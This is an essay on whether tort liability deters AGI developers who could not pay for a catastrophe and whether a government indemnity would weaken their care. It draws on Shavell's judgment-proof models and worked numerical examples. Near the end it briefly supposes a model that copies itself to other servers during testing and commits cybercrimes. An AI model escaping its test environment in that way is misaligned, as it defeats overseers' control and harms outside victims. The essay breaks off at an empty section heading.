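# Does liability deter operators who could not pay for a catastrophe, and would indemnifying AGI operators weaken accountability?

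## Liability, insolvency and indemnity: what the dispute is about

Tort liability is the legal duty to pay people one has wrongfully harmed. Victims enforce it by suing for damages, and the prospect of being sued gives a company a reason to prevent accidents. That reason is weaker when the company could do more harm than it could ever pay for. Sometimes a government promises to pay the damages itself, which is called an indemnity. People disagree about how much an indemnity reduces a company's care, and the dispute now extends to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.

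Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets asks the government for an indemnity before it will start a project that could, if it went badly wrong, do $1,000 billion of harm. One official is not worried, because the company could never pay more than a twentieth of the damages, so the indemnity would remove only a small part of the incentive it ought to have. A second official objects that $50 billion is everything the company owns. Managers who could lose everything tend to be careful, and the indemnity would remove the threat that makes them careful.

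### How liability deters

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that tort law covers nearly all civil suits against private parties except those for breach of contract. Most people know it from car accidents, but it also covers medical malpractice and defective products.

The economic case for it is short. As Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, sets it out, a company spends some amount x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident does harm h, the total cost to society is

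x + p(x)h,

the money spent on care plus the harm to be expected in spite of it. A company that must pay damages equal to h faces the same sum, so the level of care that is cheapest for the company is also the best one for everybody else. Other people's losses have become its own.

Suppose, for illustration, that the $1,000 billion accident has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and a safety programme would halve that chance. The programme would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. A company that would actually pay the whole $1,000 billion will buy the programme at any annual price below $500 million, which is what society would want.

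Legal systems apply this idea through two rules. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Either rule can produce the right amount of care, but courts applying negligence must also work out how careful the company should have been and how careful it was. Negligence is still the usual rule, and Shavell notes that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. It is unsettled which rule would govern an AI catastrophe. The Noema magazine essay *your ai breaks it you buy it* argues that courts should treat the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody understands as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make it subject to strict liability. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game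 for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents settle how careful AI companies must be, or whether the developer or the user should pay.

The choice between strict liability and negligence matters most for what economists call the activity level, which here means how many models a company trains and whether it trains the most dangerous one at all. Strict liability influences both these decisions and the care a company takes, such as how thoroughly it tests a model before release. Negligence influences only care, because a company that meets the legal standard owes nothing for the accidents that still happen and so has no reason to count them when it decides how much to do. Shavell adds that negligence has the same gap wherever courts would struggle to write a standard, and gives research and development as an example. The gap is large for a company whose most consequential decision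 may be whether to build something, and it would exist even if the company could pay for all the harm it caused.

### When the money runs out

The company in the example could not pay the full damages. Its shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they put into their shares, and victims cannot claim their other assets. Once the damages exceed what the company owns, it goes bankrupt and a court divides what is left among its creditors, usually starting with lenders who took collateral. The victims of a $1,000 billion accident would recover at most five cents on the dollar.

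Lawyers describe such a company as judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full the damages a court might award. The word suggests a penniless defendant, but a very large firm fits the definition if the harm it could do is larger still. An article in Lawfare, an outlet for legal and security analysis, separates two failures that follow: victims go uncompensated, and the firm has too little reason to reduce the risk, since its liability stops at its ability to pay. The safety programme shows the second failure. It would save this company half of a one in 1,000 chance of losing $50 billion, which comes to $25 million a year. If the programme costs $100 million, it is a bargain for society and a bad purchase for the shareholders. (Shavell's formal model of the judgment-proof firm generalises the point.)

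Liability insurance adds to the money available for victims, and it can also give the company a reason to be careful. If the insurer can see how careful the company is and sets the premium to match, the company pays for its carelessness every year instead of once after a disaster. If the insurer cannot see this, it faces moral hazard, which means the company has less reason to take care because someone else bears the loss. Insurers who fear moral hazard usually sell only partial cover, so that the customer keeps some of the risk.

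Worries about moral hazard delayed the sale of liability insurance for decades in many countries, and the Soviet Union did not allow it. Shavell defends liability insurance on the grounds that it makes buyers better off and leaves victims no worse off, since they receive full compensation either way. But this defence assumes that the injurer can pay in full, and Shavell says it needs modifying for one who cannot. The success of ordinary insurance is therefore not enough on its own to justify indemnifying a judgment-proof operator.

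### Indemnity, insurance, caps and immunity

In public debate, people often confuse several arrangements that limit what a company pays. These are easiest to tell apart by who pays the victims and who bears the loss in the end. The table shows both for the $1,000 billion accident, with illustrative figures for the insurance policy and the cap.

| Arrangement | Who pays the victims | Who bears the loss |
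|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | The operator, until its $50 billion runs out | The operator's owners and lenders lose $50 billion; victims bear $950 billion |
| Liability with $10 billion of insurance | The insurer, then the operator | The insurer loses $10 billion and the operator $50 billion; victims bear $940 billion |
| Full government indemnity | The government, directly or through the operator | Taxpayers bear $1,000 billion |
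| Liability cap of $20 billion | The operator, up to the cap | The operator loses $20 billion; victims bear $980 billion |
| Immunity | Nobody | Victims bear $1,000 billion |

A company pays no damages under either a full indemnity or an immunity, but the government compensates victims only under the indemnity. The concern that companies will grow careless therefore applies equally to both, while the concern that victims will go unpaid doesn't apply to an indemnity, provided that the government can pay. A cap on liability matters only if it is lower than what the company could pay. A $100 billion cap would change nothing for this company, because bankruptcy already limits its losses to $50 billion.

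The recent American debate has mostly concerned immunity from liability. Bracken (2026) reports in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* that in September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate". Unlike an indemnity, immunity would not have paid anyone, but Bessent's argument was about deterrence, so it would also count against a full indemnity. The administration's position has since loosened a little. By November, officials on President Trump's AI task force were recommending that agencies ease liability to encourage disclosure, according to Eastland (2026) in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*.

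Contractors who work for a government may already have some immunity. Governments often have sovereign immunity, the doctrine that nobody may sue the state without its consent. In 1988 the US Supreme Court accepted a related defence for military contractors who follow the government's specifications and disclose the hazards they know of. An indemnity matters for claims that such defences do not block.

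An indemnity also need not cover all damages. A government could promise to pay only the damages above $50 billion. Victims would then receive full compensation and the company would still lose everything it had, so neither official in the opening example would have much reason to object about incentives. Actual indemnity clauses contain exclusions too, commonly for wilful misconduct by senior managers.

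### Why governments make the promise

Governments indemnify companies mainly because insurers will not cover certain risks and companies will not take on the work without insurance. The best recent evidence is *Defense Contracting* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Insurers told GAO that they routinely exclude nuclear risks and do not expect to cover classified work, because they cannot see what they would be insuring. Nobody involved could consistently estimate the probability or cost of a catastrophic accident. One such accident could exhaust a contractor's insurance and all its other assets, and contractors said that without an indemnity the work would be "financially untenable".

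NASA had the same difficulty with its Space Launch System rocket and Orion spacecraft. All six prime contractors relied on the same small group of insurers. The insurers at first wanted to withdraw because one accident could bring claims on every policy at once. The parties eventually wrote a single policy covering all the contractors, and NASA indemnified the contractors for the risk above the policy's limits.

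Contractors have an obvious interest in saying they need indemnities, and agencies have not always believed them. *Federal Government Indemnification of Government Contractors* (1988), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, found that most agencies did not think the limits on indemnities were deterring bidders. Contractors disagreed, pointing to shrinking insurance markets. GAO's cases give the contractors some support. One firm declined to order components with long lead times while it was negotiating over missiles carried on Virginia-class submarines. The Defense Logistics Agency listed some spare parts as "non-procurable" after officials could not agree on what hazard the supplier faced. But a firm that holds back during a negotiation may still have signed without an indemnity.

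Requests for indemnity are rare, and the government nearly always grants them. The Defense Department components that GAO reviewed reported about 348 requests between 2008 and 2022. The Navy received 281 of them, during a period in which it had 3.6 million contract actions. The components approved 328 requests, four were still pending, and the Navy could not confirm an outcome for the other 16. GAO counted no denials. Approval may be so common partly because contractors ask only when they expect to succeed. The count is also incomplete, since the Air Force supplied nothing from before 2014 and only the Navy reported on classified requests. The rules do not require a dollar ceiling on these promises, so nobody knows how much the department might owe.

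None of the components reported paying a claim in those 15 years, and the Administrative Conference had found almost no claims in the three decades before 1988. This record makes indemnities look cheap, but it is very weak evidence about whether they make contractors careless. Catastrophes are rare whether or not firms cut corners, so either official would have predicted none in a few hundred contracts.

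Another reason for governments to make the promise is that they may end up paying anyway. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that no government can credibly commit to refusing relief after a major disaster, or to letting a critical industry fail. If so, a written indemnity partly replaces an unwritten one, and the government can attach conditions to the written one. Trout excludes existential risks from this financial argument because a government is judgment-proof against those too.

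AI companies now face an insurance market similar to the one defence contractors describe. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reporting that state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when the AI company Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

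### Two questions

The officials in the opening example are answering different questions. The first is asking how far liability falls short of the incentive a company ought to have. In the example, the safety programme is worth $500 million a year to society and $25 million to the company, so liability supplies 5 per cent of the ideal incentive. The second is asking how much of the existing incentive an indemnity removes. On this arithmetic, a complete indemnity that costs the company nothing removes all $25 million. The first official is relaxed because this is only a twentieth of the ideal incentive, while the second is worried because it is all the incentive the company had. With the indemnity in place, a $20 million programme that halved the risk would no longer be worth buying for the company.

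The arithmetic counts only damages and assumes that managers have no special dread of a small chance of ruin. If they do, liability deters them more than the 5 per cent figure implies, but a full indemnity would also remove more deterrence, because it lifts the threat of ruinous damages. If managers are careful because of the company's reputation, or the cost and misery of years in court, much of their incentive could survive an indemnity. Someone who thinks liability hardly deters such a company can grant the indemnity without worrying about lost deterrence, but has to find another way to make the company careful.

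## The case that an operator who cannot pay is barely deterred

The first official's view rests on an economics paper, Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The paper models how an operator that can make an accident less likely, but could never pay for one, behaves when only the threat of damages pushes it to be careful. People who write about AI now use the idea routinely. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), for instance, gives the judgment-proof problem as one of three reasons why leading AI companies spend too little on safety, along with the race between them and slow regulation.

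### Shavell's model

The model still uses x for dollars spent on care and p(x) for the probability of an accident, and it assumes that each extra dollar of care lowers that probability by less than the one before. The harm is now L, and the operator has assets y, which are less than L. Under strict liability, the operator owes L after any accident but can pay at most y.

As before, the best level of care for society minimises

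x + p(x)L,

which means buying care until one more dollar of it prevents only one dollar of expected harm. An operator that can lose at most y, and has no special fear of risk, minimises

x + p(x)y

instead. It stops when one more dollar of care saves it one dollar of its own expected losses. If L is twenty times y, that extra dollar would still have prevented $20 of harm. Shavell's own illustration is a person with $30,000, who will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

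Suppose the same company, with $50 billion, faces a 1 per cent chance each year of the accident that does $1,000 billion of harm. A safety programme that cut the chance to 0.5 per cent would be worth $5 billion a year to society (0.005 × $1,000 billion) and $250 million a year to the company (0.005 × $50 billion). The company's share of the benefit is still a twentieth, and the company would turn the programme down if it cost $300 million a year.

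The company may still take more than a twentieth of the care it should. Suppose the programme costs only $100 million a year, and the company can buy further programmes at the same price, each of which halves the remaining risk. The first saves the company $250 million a year and the second saves $125 million, so it buys both. The third would save only $62.5 million, so the company stops at two, while society would want it to buy six. The table shows what operators with different assets would do.

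| Operator's assets | Programmes it buys | Yearly chance of an accident | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0 | 1% | $10 billion |
| $50 billion | 2 | 0.25% | $2.5 billion |
| $200 billion | 4 | about 0.06% | about $0.6 billion |
| $1,000 billion | 6 | about 0.016% | about $0.16 billion |

The figures are invented, but Shavell proves the same pattern. Under strict liability, an operator with few enough assets takes no care, and above that point its care rises with its assets. Under negligence, an operator needs fewer assets before it takes the right level of care, because it owes nothing if it takes the required care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, mentions the economist Randolph Beard's objection that money spent on care is partly money the victims would otherwise have received, but agrees with Shavell that this matters less the rarer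 the accident.

A judgment-proof operator will also take on too many dangerous projects. It goes ahead whenever a project's benefit to it, b, is greater than x + p(x)y, but it should do so only if b is greater than x + p(x)L. The company with $50 billion spends $200 million a year on its two programmes and expects to lose another $125 million a year to liability, so it will take on any project that earns more than $325 million a year. Yet even with all six programmes in place, the project would cost society about $756 million a year in safety spending and expected harm. The company would therefore build a project that earns $500 million a year, although that is less than the project would cost society. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage because the most it can lose is $100 million.

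Insurance could in principle correct both problems, but a judgment-proof operator has little reason to buy it. At the original risk of 1 per cent, a fair premium for full cover would be $10 billion a year. Only $0.5 billion of this would cover losses that the company would otherwise bear. The other $9.5 billion would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral operator in this position buys no cover. A risk-averse operator buys cover only once its assets pass some threshold, which is higher if insurers cannot observe how careful it is. The operators with the least reason to take care are therefore also the least likely to have an insurer monitoring them.

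### Arranging to have less to lose

Shavell takes the operator's assets as given, but owners can reduce them on purpose. The law professor Lynn LoPucki thought that American business was starting to do this on a large scale. *The Death of Liability* (LoPucki 1996) compares the legal system to a poker game in which players can win without putting any chips in the pot, where the chips are the assets a court could seize.

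A company can shield its assets from liability in several ways. It can borrow against everything it owns, so that its lenders are paid before accident victims in a bankruptcy. It can also put the dangerous work in one company and the valuable assets in another, so that victims who win in court can collect very little. LoPucki's figures suggest that unsecured creditors, a group that includes accident victims, could expect to recover little in bankruptcy. In the 1920s they recovered more than ten cents on the dollar when creditors forced a firm into liquidation. By 1976 the average across all bankruptcy cases was under one cent.

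LoPucki describes a project that is bad for society but becomes more attractive to its investors the better they protect themselves. It costs 40 and produces something worth 100, with an even chance of also causing 130 of harm. Society gains 60 without an accident and loses 70 with one, so on average it loses 5. The investors can lose only their 40, so on average they gain 10. If secured lenders put up 30 of the 40, they get their money back ahead of the victims after an accident, and the investors and lenders together lose only 10. Their combined average gain rises to 25, although the project is just as dangerous.

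The effects of secured debt are more mixed than this suggests. In *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, Che and Spier (2008) study an entrepreneur who uses it to shield assets from accident victims. They find, as LoPucki would expect, that the entrepreneur borrows more than is good for society. But for any given amount of borrowing, the entrepreneur takes better precautions with secured debt than with junior debt or outside shareholders. Presumably this is because lenders who expect repayment even after an accident charge less, which leaves the entrepreneur with more to lose.

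A company might also try to avoid liability by hiring a nearly insolvent contractor to do the dangerous work. *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) explains that this can backfire. The contractor has little to lose and takes less care, and the extra accidents can create more liability than the arrangement avoids. Oil companies faced heavier liability after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, and they responded by contracting out less. This evidence comes from only one industry after one famous accident, but it goes against the assumption that companies facing more liability will always shift it to someone poorer.

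LoPucki's boldest claim was that computers had made the necessary record-keeping cheap, and that "soon no one will have significant chips in the pot". The evidence from the time doesn't support this. White (1998), in *Corporate judgment proofing*, examined financial data on almost all American public companies and called LoPucki's story "fictional". The typical company's assets stayed at about 1.75 times its liabilities, fewer companies had significant secured debt, and companies' liability insurance coverage did not change markedly between 1981 and 1995.

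Schwarcz (1999), in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*, argues that a company that sells or mortgages its assets receives cash, which victims can claim. It becomes judgment-proof only if it then pays the cash out to its shareholders. An unrelated buyer or lender has little reason to help with this, given the taxes, the bad publicity and the risk of personal or even criminal liability. Deals between companies in the same group are easier to arrange, but Schwarcz argues that the law has long had ways to police them. Mooney agrees on both points in *Judgment proofing, bankruptcy policy, and the dark side of tort liability*, a comment published alongside Schwarcz's paper.

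These replies are persuasive about ordinary companies with ordinary liabilities, but weaker on catastrophes. LoPucki cites a survey of 729 fairly large North American firms in which the cost of liability averaged about 0.25% of revenue, or roughly $5 million a year for the average firm. Few managers would reorganise a company to save that. A company that could owe more than its entire value has a much stronger motive to do so, and White accepts that LoPucki's real concern is mass torts. White's data also combine each parent company with its subsidiaries, so a subsidiary with almost no assets would not show up.

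The company in the example is judgment-proof even without a scheme, because the accident would cause damage of twenty times the company's value. A scheme would weaken deterrence further. If the company borrowed $40 billion against its assets and paid the money to its shareholders, the owners would have $10 billion left to lose, and the table shows that an operator with $10 billion at stake buys no safety programmes.

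### Harm that no court could compensate

The precautions considered so far only make an accident less likely, but others limit the damage, such as being able to shut an AI system down quickly after something goes wrong. Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, a Noema essay that argues for strict liability, that once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, it has no financial reason to care how much larger they get. Suppose a precaution leaves the chance of an accident at 1 per cent but limits the harm to $100 billion instead of $1,000 billion. It would spare society $9 billion of expected harm a year. The company would lose its $50 billion either way, so liability gives it no incentive to take the precaution. The figure of a twentieth therefore overstates the effect of liability in this case.

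In the most extreme cases, nobody could sue. Weil points out that human extinction would leave no one to bring a lawsuit, and that a lesser catastrophe could still be disruptive enough to stop the courts from working. The operator's assets then make no difference, because no court could make it pay. Trout, in the 2024 paper on uninsurable risks, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem". The people who run the company would presumably die too, which may well make them careful, but that motive doesn't come from liability, so an indemnity couldn't remove it.

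The first official is right about these harms, because a promise to pay damages that no one will ever claim removes no incentive. But an indemnity for an AGI operator would probably cover smaller accidents as well, and the precautions against small and large accidents may overlap. Trout expects that reducing catastrophic risks will also reduce existential ones to the extent that the two are correlated. If so, a company that tests its models thoroughly because it fears a $40 billion lawsuit also gives everyone some protection against much worse outcomes. An indemnity that covered the $40 billion could weaken that protection, even though the company never had reason to fear liability for extinction itself.

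The strength of this protection depends on whether catastrophic failures tend to be preceded by smaller ones. Weil, whose own proposals rely on such warnings, concedes that they may be rare. If an AI system behaved well until it had the chance to do something irreversible, the company would have no small lawsuits to worry about, so an indemnity would remove less deterrence.

### From insolvency to a harmless indemnity

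The argument that an indemnity does little damage to incentives can now be set out in full:

1. The harm an operator could do is far greater than its assets.
2. Liability deters the operator only through the assets it could lose.
3. So liability supplies only a small part of the incentive the operator ought to have.
4. An indemnity takes away only the incentive that liability supplies.
5. So an indemnity takes away very little.

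Harm far exceeds the operator's assets in only some accidents. The company with $50 billion might also face a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident that does $10 billion of harm, which it could pay for in full. A programme that halved the risk would be worth $100 million a year to both society and the company, so liability works as it should for accidents of this size. An indemnity that covered every accident would remove that incentive. An argument based on trillion-dollar disasters therefore supports an indemnity only for disasters of that size.

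Many people would also argue that operators have reasons to be careful besides protecting their assets. Managers may care about their reputations or dread years in court, and an indemnity might leave some of those motives in place.

Even if both premises are true, and the only accident in question is the one that does $1,000 billion of harm, the last step of the argument is wrong because it relies on the first official's figure to answer the second official's question. The $0.25 billion that the first safety programme saves the company is small compared with the ideal, but it may be all the incentive that liability gives the company to buy the programme.

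In the earlier example, the company with $50 billion bought two safety programmes at $100 million each. If it had a free, full indemnity, it would have no financial reason to buy either. The yearly chance of an accident would rise from 0.25 per cent back to 1 per cent, and expected harm would rise from $2.5 billion a year to $10 billion. Without the indemnity, the company had only a twentieth of the ideal incentive, but that prevented $7.5 billion of expected harm a year, about three-quarters of what the full incentive would have prevented. The first programmes an operator buys do the most good, so a small fraction of the ideal incentive can prevent a much larger fraction of the harm.

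Shavell saw the same danger in compulsory insurance. His 1986 paper explains why judgment-proof operators take too little care, and also how requiring insurance could lead them to take even less. Suppose a utility worth $200 million runs a nuclear plant that could do about $1 billion of harm. The law requires it to carry $1 billion of insurance, but the insurer cannot tell how well it trains its staff. The utility may then decide not to pay for better training. Without the policy, it would have had $200 million of its own at risk, which might have been enough to make it pay for the training. More generally, Shavell proves that a fully insured operator takes no care if the insurer cannot observe its care, whereas without the requirement it would usually have taken some.

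A free indemnity from a government that doesn't monitor the operator has the same effect on care, and it is worse because it also removes a reason not to build. The utility has to pay a premium that reflects the expected harm, so it won't build a plant whose risks exceed its benefits. An operator with a free indemnity pays no premium, so it can profit from building such a plant.

Trout's later paper also supports the second official's way of counting. It compares insurance with the incentives companies actually have without it, however distorted, and treats moral hazard as growing with the amount of cover. On that approach, a full indemnity has the most moral hazard to overcome, and that hazard still counts even if the company could not pay for the worst accidents.

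The first official's conclusion can still be right, depending on what safety costs. If each programme cost $300 million instead of $100 million, the company would buy none of them with or without an indemnity, so the indemnity would make no difference to its care. An AGI company probably faces both cheap and expensive precautions. Some extra testing before a release might cost well under $250 million, while holding back a major model for a year could cost many times that. An indemnity might then lead the company to drop the cheap precautions, but it would not affect the expensive ones, which the company would not take even if it were liable.

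## The case that liability still disciplines such an operator

The second official can be right only if liability is already making the company more careful. In the last example, the threat of losing $50 billion did lead the company to buy two safety programmes. But that example used the simplest version of Shavell's model, in which the company loses only its present assets, pays for every accident however careful it was, and faces only one kind of disaster. More realistic assumptions mostly make liability look stronger, although some make much less difference than their supporters hope.

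### The company's future earnings

Bankruptcy takes more from a company's owners than the money it holds today. They also lose the profits it would have gone on to earn, whether the company closes or its creditors take it over. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric built this into a model in 2017, and Trout, who summarises it, says that it gives firms a "survival motive". Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, makes a similar point in a footnote. If an accident would also cost the company its gain from the activity, g, the company chooses its care to minimise

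x + p(x)(y + g)

instead of x + p(x)y, and so it takes more care.

If victims could seize the company's $50 billion of assets, and investors expected future profits worth another $150 billion, an accident that bankrupted the company would cost its owners $200 billion. With that much to lose, the company would buy four of the $100 million programmes instead of two, cutting the yearly chance of the accident from 0.25 per cent to about 0.06 per cent.

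This extra deterrence exists only if the $50 billion leaves out future profits. In the model in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997), a hazardous firm is worth what its shareholders can expect to receive from it, and they lose that amount if an accident bankrupts it. If $50 billion is what investors would pay for the whole company, it already includes future profits, and adding them would count them twice. Some companies also have little to lose beyond their capital. In the same model, a firm that earns only the ordinary return is worth no more than its capital, because its shareholders could earn as much elsewhere.

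A company's wish to survive can also lead it to spend less on safety, because that spending makes it more likely to run out of money even without an accident. Evans and Gilpatric find that a company may take more care than is best for society if accidents are the main threat to its survival, but takes even less care than Shavell's model predicts if the main threat is commercial failure. Suppose the first safety programme cuts the chance of a ruinous accident by half a percentage point, but paying for it raises the chance of commercial failure by the same amount. The programme then leaves the company $100 million poorer and no more likely to survive. Trout adds that the problem could be worse in an industry short of money, where leading firms may bet everything on a risky new product, hoping to eliminate their competitors.

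Data on pollution fit the prediction about struggling firms. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed roughly 350 American firms that eventually declared bankruptcy. As bankruptcy approached, the rate at which they released pollutants beyond their permitted limits rose by 50 per cent, and returned to normal after they filed. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that firms have more spills when their cash flow falls. Neither result shows that the firms were careless because they had less to lose, since a firm short of cash may be unable to afford repairs it wants to make. Preliminary work on oil and gas companies by Bellon and Boualam (2024), in *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, gives more direct evidence of the motive. These companies pollute more intensively as their finances get worse, using dirty practices that save money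 now but create liabilities later.

A company with a valuable future also has a strong reason to protect it by putting hazardous work in a separate company. When Congress was about to remove the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, some shippers prepared to divide their fleets into companies that each owned a single ship. The owner of a single-ship company loses one tanker after a spill and keeps the rest of the business. Such companies owned 29.6 per cent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 per cent in 1991, according to figures that van 't Veld and colleagues cite. Much of that rise may have come before the new law, so the figures are only suggestive.

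### Due care as a way out of liability

A negligence rule can give a judgment-proof company a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does, because a company that meets the legal standard owes nothing.

Suppose the law requires the first safety programme and nothing more. Under strict liability, the programme is worth $0.25 billion a year to the company, because it halves an expected loss of $0.5 billion (0.01 × $50 billion). Under negligence, a company with the programme owes no damages even if the accident happens, so it will pay up to the full $0.5 billion for the programme. This is only a tenth of the programme's $5 billion value to society, but twice the incentive that strict liability provides.

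Shavell proves a general version of this result. A company with few enough assets ignores the legal standard and takes the same care as it would under strict liability. Above some level of assets it takes exactly the care that the law requires, and that level is lower than the harm it could cause. The condition appears in Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*. If the standard costs x* to meet, a company with assets t will meet it when

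x* ≤ x′ + p(x′)t,

where x′ is the care the company would choose if it had to pay for every accident. The left side is the cost of complying. The right side is the cost of being negligent, which includes some spending on care as well as expected damages.

Now suppose the law requires all six programmes that society would want, which cost $600 million a year in total. Buying two programmes and risking liability would still cost the company only $325 million, so it would not comply. A company would need $320 billion in assets before compliance became cheaper. The requirement still works much better than strict liability, under which a company would need $640 billion before it bought all six.

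A demanding standard may therefore have no effect on the companies with the least to lose. Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, show that courts could get more care from such a company by lowering the standard. If the law required only three programmes, complying would cost $300 million, less than $325 million, so the company would buy three instead of two. Courts may well be reluctant to adopt this rule, because it would set a lower standard for a company that could pay less of the damage.

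A negligence rule also discourages the project itself slightly less than strict liability does. With three programmes and no liability, the company would go ahead if the project earned more than $300 million a year, compared with $325 million under strict liability. The project would cost society $1.55 billion a year in safety spending and expected harm.

All of this assumes that the company knows what due care is and expects courts to recognise it. Neither is certain for a new technology, and Eastland reported that few precedents settle how careful AI companies must be. The table shows how much the company would pay for the first programme, depending on how courts behaved.

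| What courts do after an accident | Most the company would pay per year |
|---|---|
| Hold it liable only if it lacked the programme | $500 million |
| Hold it liable every time, with or without the programme | $250 million |
| Hold it liable half the time, with or without the programme | $125 million |
| Never hold it liable, because nobody can prove what due care was | Nothing |

If judges treat the accident itself as proof of carelessness, negligence becomes strict liability in practice. If their verdicts are unrelated to what the company did, a safety programme helps the company only by making an accident less likely, and the company has some chance of escaping liability even without one. The worst case is when victims cannot show what a careful developer would have done differently. A negligence rule would then give the company no reason to take care, while strict liability would still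 give it some.

Courts also usually require proof that the negligence caused the accident. The programme would prevent half of the accidents that a company could have without it. If courts could identify the other half and excused the company from paying for them, skipping the programme would cost the company only $250 million a year in expected damages. A negligence rule would then have no advantage over strict liability. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest thought their findings would still hold if courts required proof of causation. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan include this requirement in a model and find that a negligence rule can sometimes leave society worse off than strict liability.

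In Shavell's model, a company that can escape liability by taking due care does not need liability insurance, although a risk-averse one might buy some if it were unsure how courts would rule. By the same reasoning, a company that asks for an indemnity against negligence claims probably doubts that due care would protect it, or does not expect to take due care.

### Money that would have gone to the victims

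Shavell's model also leaves out the fact that some of the money spent on care would otherwise have gone to victims. Beard (1990) showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* that a company that might go bankrupt could therefore take too much care as well as too little.

Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give a simple version of the argument. A company with assets A that could not pay in full minimises

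x + p(x)(A − x).

An extra dollar of care costs an operator that could not pay for a catastrophe only 1 − p(x) dollars on average, because there is a chance p(x) that the victims would have taken that dollar anyway. Researchers also find that a negligence rule still produces the right level of care at lower asset levels than strict liability does.

The effect can be large when accidents are likely. Suppose a company with $50 billion has a 50 per cent chance of causing $60 billion of harm, and a precaution would reduce the chance to 25 per cent. The precaution is worth $15 billion to society. If the company spends c on it, only $50 billion − c remains to pay damages, so its expected costs are c + 0.25 × ($50 billion − c), compared with $25 billion if it does nothing. It would pay up to about $16.7 billion, which is more than the precaution is worth to society.

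The discount on care is smaller when the catastrophe is rare. If the first safety programme costs c, the company's expected costs are c + 0.005 × ($50 billion − c) with it and $0.5 billion without it. The company will pay up to about $251 million for the programme instead of $250 million, because the discount is only half a cent on the dollar.

Even that small discount may disappear. Van 't Veld and colleagues point out that a company acting for its shareholders would pay out spare cash as dividends before an accident, so that victims could not claim it. A dollar spent on safety is then a dollar shareholders would otherwise have kept. They add that the discount depends on how often the company can change its spending, because an accident is less likely within a month than within a year.

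A company can also spend too much on one precaution and too little on another. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, show that a judgment-proof company may overspend on making accidents less likely, but never on measures that only limit the damage. Such measures save the company nothing if an accident would bankrupt it anyway.

A company may still limit the damage from an accident if doing so would reduce the harm to an amount it could pay. Suppose a shutdown system costing $300 million a year would limit the harm from the $1,000 billion accident to $10 billion. The best choice for society would be to buy this system and none of the other programmes, at a total cost of $400 million a year including expected harm. The company would bear that whole cost, because it could pay for a $10 billion accident. Buying two prevention programmes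 and leaving the harm at $1,000 billion would cost it only $325 million a year. It would therefore buy those two programmes, which society would not want alongside a shutdown system, and would not buy the shutdown system unless its price fell below $225 million a year. Heavy spending on preventing accidents is thus weak evidence that a company is taking the right precautions.

### Accidents the company could pay for

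Precautions a company takes against accidents it could pay for may also protect against those it could not. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest allow for both by letting the harm vary from one accident to the next.

Suppose the company still faces a 1 per cent chance each year of the $1,000 billion accident, but also a 20 per cent chance of one that does $5 billion of harm. Each programme halves both risks. The first programme now saves the company $750 million a year, of which $500 million comes from making the smaller accident less likely. The company buys three programmes instead of two, so the chance of the catastrophe falls from 0.25 per cent to 0.125 per cent. The smaller accident alone would justify all three programmes, even if the company's managers ignored the catastrophe.

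This is probably the best theoretical reason to think that liability disciplines a company whose worst accident is far beyond its means, because it relies on damages the company would pay. But it works only if the same precautions help against both smaller accidents and the worst one. On a ship, radar helps prevent both minor collisions and sinkings. Lifeboats matter only when the ship is sinking, so an owner who thought only about minor collisions would have no reason to carry them.

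AI has both kinds of hazard. Trout lists bad advice to a consumer and the copying of protected text among the small, frequent accidents. One of the catastrophes is a bug introduced by an AI coding agent that shuts down a major technology platform. The overlap in precautions may be large here, because careful testing of the agent's code could catch minor bugs as well as disastrous ones. Another is a model that copies itself to other servers while still in testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. Filters for copyrighted text would do nothing to prevent this, and a more secure testing environment would not prevent lawsuits over bad advice. A programme that reduces only the risk of escape is still worth just $250 million a year to the company, however many smaller lawsuits it faces. Those lawsuits might even increase that risk if they lead managers to move scarce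 safety staff to the problems people sue over.

Companies would take some care to prevent smaller accidents even without liability. Trout's review of the economic literature finds that liability generally matters less when the victims are customers, because customers can avoid products they think are unsafe. It matters more when the victims are strangers to the company, as most victims of an escaped model would be.

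### The cost of being sued

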